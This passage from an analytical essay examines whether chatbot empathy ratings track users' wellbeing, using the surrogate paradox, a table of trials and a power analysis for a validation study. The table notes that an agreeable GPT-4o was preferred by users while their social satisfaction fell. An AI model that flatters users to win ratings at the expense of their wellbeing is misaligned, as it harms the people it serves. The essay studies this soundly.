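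*Criteria for surrogate end points* named this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even with surrogates that meet several formal definitions. It can also occur when the surrogate and the outcome are highly correlated, as VanderWeele (2013) points out in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher ratings must go with outcomes that are at least as good. The treatment must not lower ratings at any point on the scale. Among people who give the same rating, those who had the treatment must do at least as well as those who did not. The warmer chatbot meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because its users are 6 points worse off at either rating. Checking the third condition requires outcome data, so a company that collected only ratings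 could not detect this failure.

Kirk and colleagues' trial includes a somewhat similar comparison. Being randomly assigned to discuss personal matters instead of policy made people feel better understood, by about 0.14 SD, but left their emotional health 0.06 SD worse. This would be a surrogate paradox if, within each group, the people who felt better understood also ended the month in better emotional health. However, the loss was tiny, and this comparison varied the topic of conversation rather than the quality of the replies.

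### The trials side by side

The table gives the difference in rating and the difference in outcome for the main trials. In each row, the differences describe the result for the first option named.

| Comparison | Length | Difference in rating | Difference in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues: caring or formal assistant | 15 minutes | Feeling heard 45.7 points higher out of 100 | Loneliness fell 6.6 points more out of 100 |
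| Kirk and colleagues: warm or cool models | 4 weeks | Feeling understood 0.40 SD higher | Emotional health 0.00 SD; social health 0.04 SD better, not significant |
| Kirk and colleagues: personal or policy conversations | 4 weeks | Feeling understood 0.14 SD higher | Emotional health 0.06 SD worse |
| Ibrahim and colleagues: agreeable or neutral GPT-4o | 3 weeks | In a separate test, 54.6% chose the agreeable version from three | No difference in emotional wellbeing; satisfaction with social contact 0.20 SD lower |
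| Student texting trial: supportive chatbot or fellow student | 2 weeks | Higher empathy score from a model judge | Loneliness fell by about 2% instead of 9% |
| Li and colleagues: most or least empathetic exercise coach | 1 week per version | 0.34 points higher, not significant | Weekly change in daily steps 194 higher, not significant |
| Fréget and colleagues: daily AI conversations or life as usual | 4 weeks | Talks more pleasant than the control group's own | Lonelier and less satisfied with life |
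| Shoshani and colleagues: therapy chatbot or waiting list | 12 weeks | None, because a waiting list offers nothing to rate | Anxiety 2.15 points lower on the GAD-7 |

The rating and the outcome clearly improve together only in the first row, where people answered both sets of questions within minutes of the same conversation. In the trials that lasted at least two weeks and had some kind of rating for both options, the better-rated option had no statistically significant advantage on any measure of wellbeing, and it did worse on several. The therapy chatbot clearly helped, but the trial didn't compare it with a lower-rated chatbot, so it can't show whether the rating was related to the benefit.

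Computing a correlation from these rows would be a mistake because the ratings come from different sources (users, a model judge and a vote on which version to keep), and what the AI is compared with also changes from row to row.

### A study that could test a leaderboard

To test whether chatbots with higher empathy ratings also do more for users' wellbeing, researchers would need to randomly assign people to many different models and collect ratings and outcomes from the same people. Each participant would use one model for at least a month, through an interface that hides its name, and the developers would have to leave the models unchanged throughout. An extra group could keep a diary on the same subjects, so that the study could also test whether even the best model helped more than keeping a diary.

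Participants would rate how well the model understood them and fill in questionnaires about their lives at the start and end of the study. Outside readers and a model judge could score the same conversations. The study could then compare all three kinds of rating with the changes in the questionnaire answers. It might find, for example, that participants' ratings rank the models correctly while the judge's don't.

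One rating per person would not be enough, because people's opinions of a chatbot change over time. The sense of being understood declined in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but Li and colleagues found that ratings of their exercise coach's empathy tended to rise by 0.24 points a week, a trend just short of statistical significance. Over five weeks that adds up to about 1.2 points, more than three times the difference between the most and least empathetic versions. A model's place on the leaderboard could therefore depend on which week people rated it.

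The number of models matters as much as the number of people. With three models, ranking them by average rating and by average outcome would give the same order by chance one time in six. With 20 models, the correlation between the two averages has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

The averages also need to be accurate. Suppose the models' true effects on wellbeing vary with an SD of 0.1, measured in SDs of individual scores, and that people who start with the same score later differ by about 0.5 SD, as in Kirk's trial. With 125 people per model, the share of the variation between the models' averages that reflects real differences is

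0.1² / (0.1² + 0.5²/125) = 0.01 / 0.012 ≈ 83%

The remaining noise would make a true correlation of 0.7 appear as about 0.64 (0.7 × √0.83). A study of 20 such models, with 2,500 people in all, would detect the correlation almost nine times out of ten.

But the models may differ by less than 0.1 SD, given that warm and cool versions of one model did not detectably differ in their effect on emotional health. If the difference is half as large, the same accuracy requires four times as many people, or 10,000. The French trial had over 12,000. The models might also not differ at all, in which case ratings could not be used to rank them by outcome, and users could choose the one they enjoy or the cheapest.

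Following people for longer is harder. Only 37.1% of the Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' panel answered again after about a year. At that rate, a study would have to start with about 27,000 people to end with 10,000. About a quarter of those who did answer (108 of 439) had stopped using chatbots altogether. A randomised study should still count such people in the group for the model they were assigned, because a model that most users abandon may do little good even if the remaining users rate it highly.

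With results for enough models, researchers could also calculate what Weir and Taylor call the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in a surrogate that justifies expecting an improvement in the outcome. For chatbots, this would be the smallest lead in empathy ratings that justifies expecting a new model's users to be better off. If the link between ratings and wellbeing is as weak as it appears in the CanRelax data, that lead could be larger than any that real models achieve.
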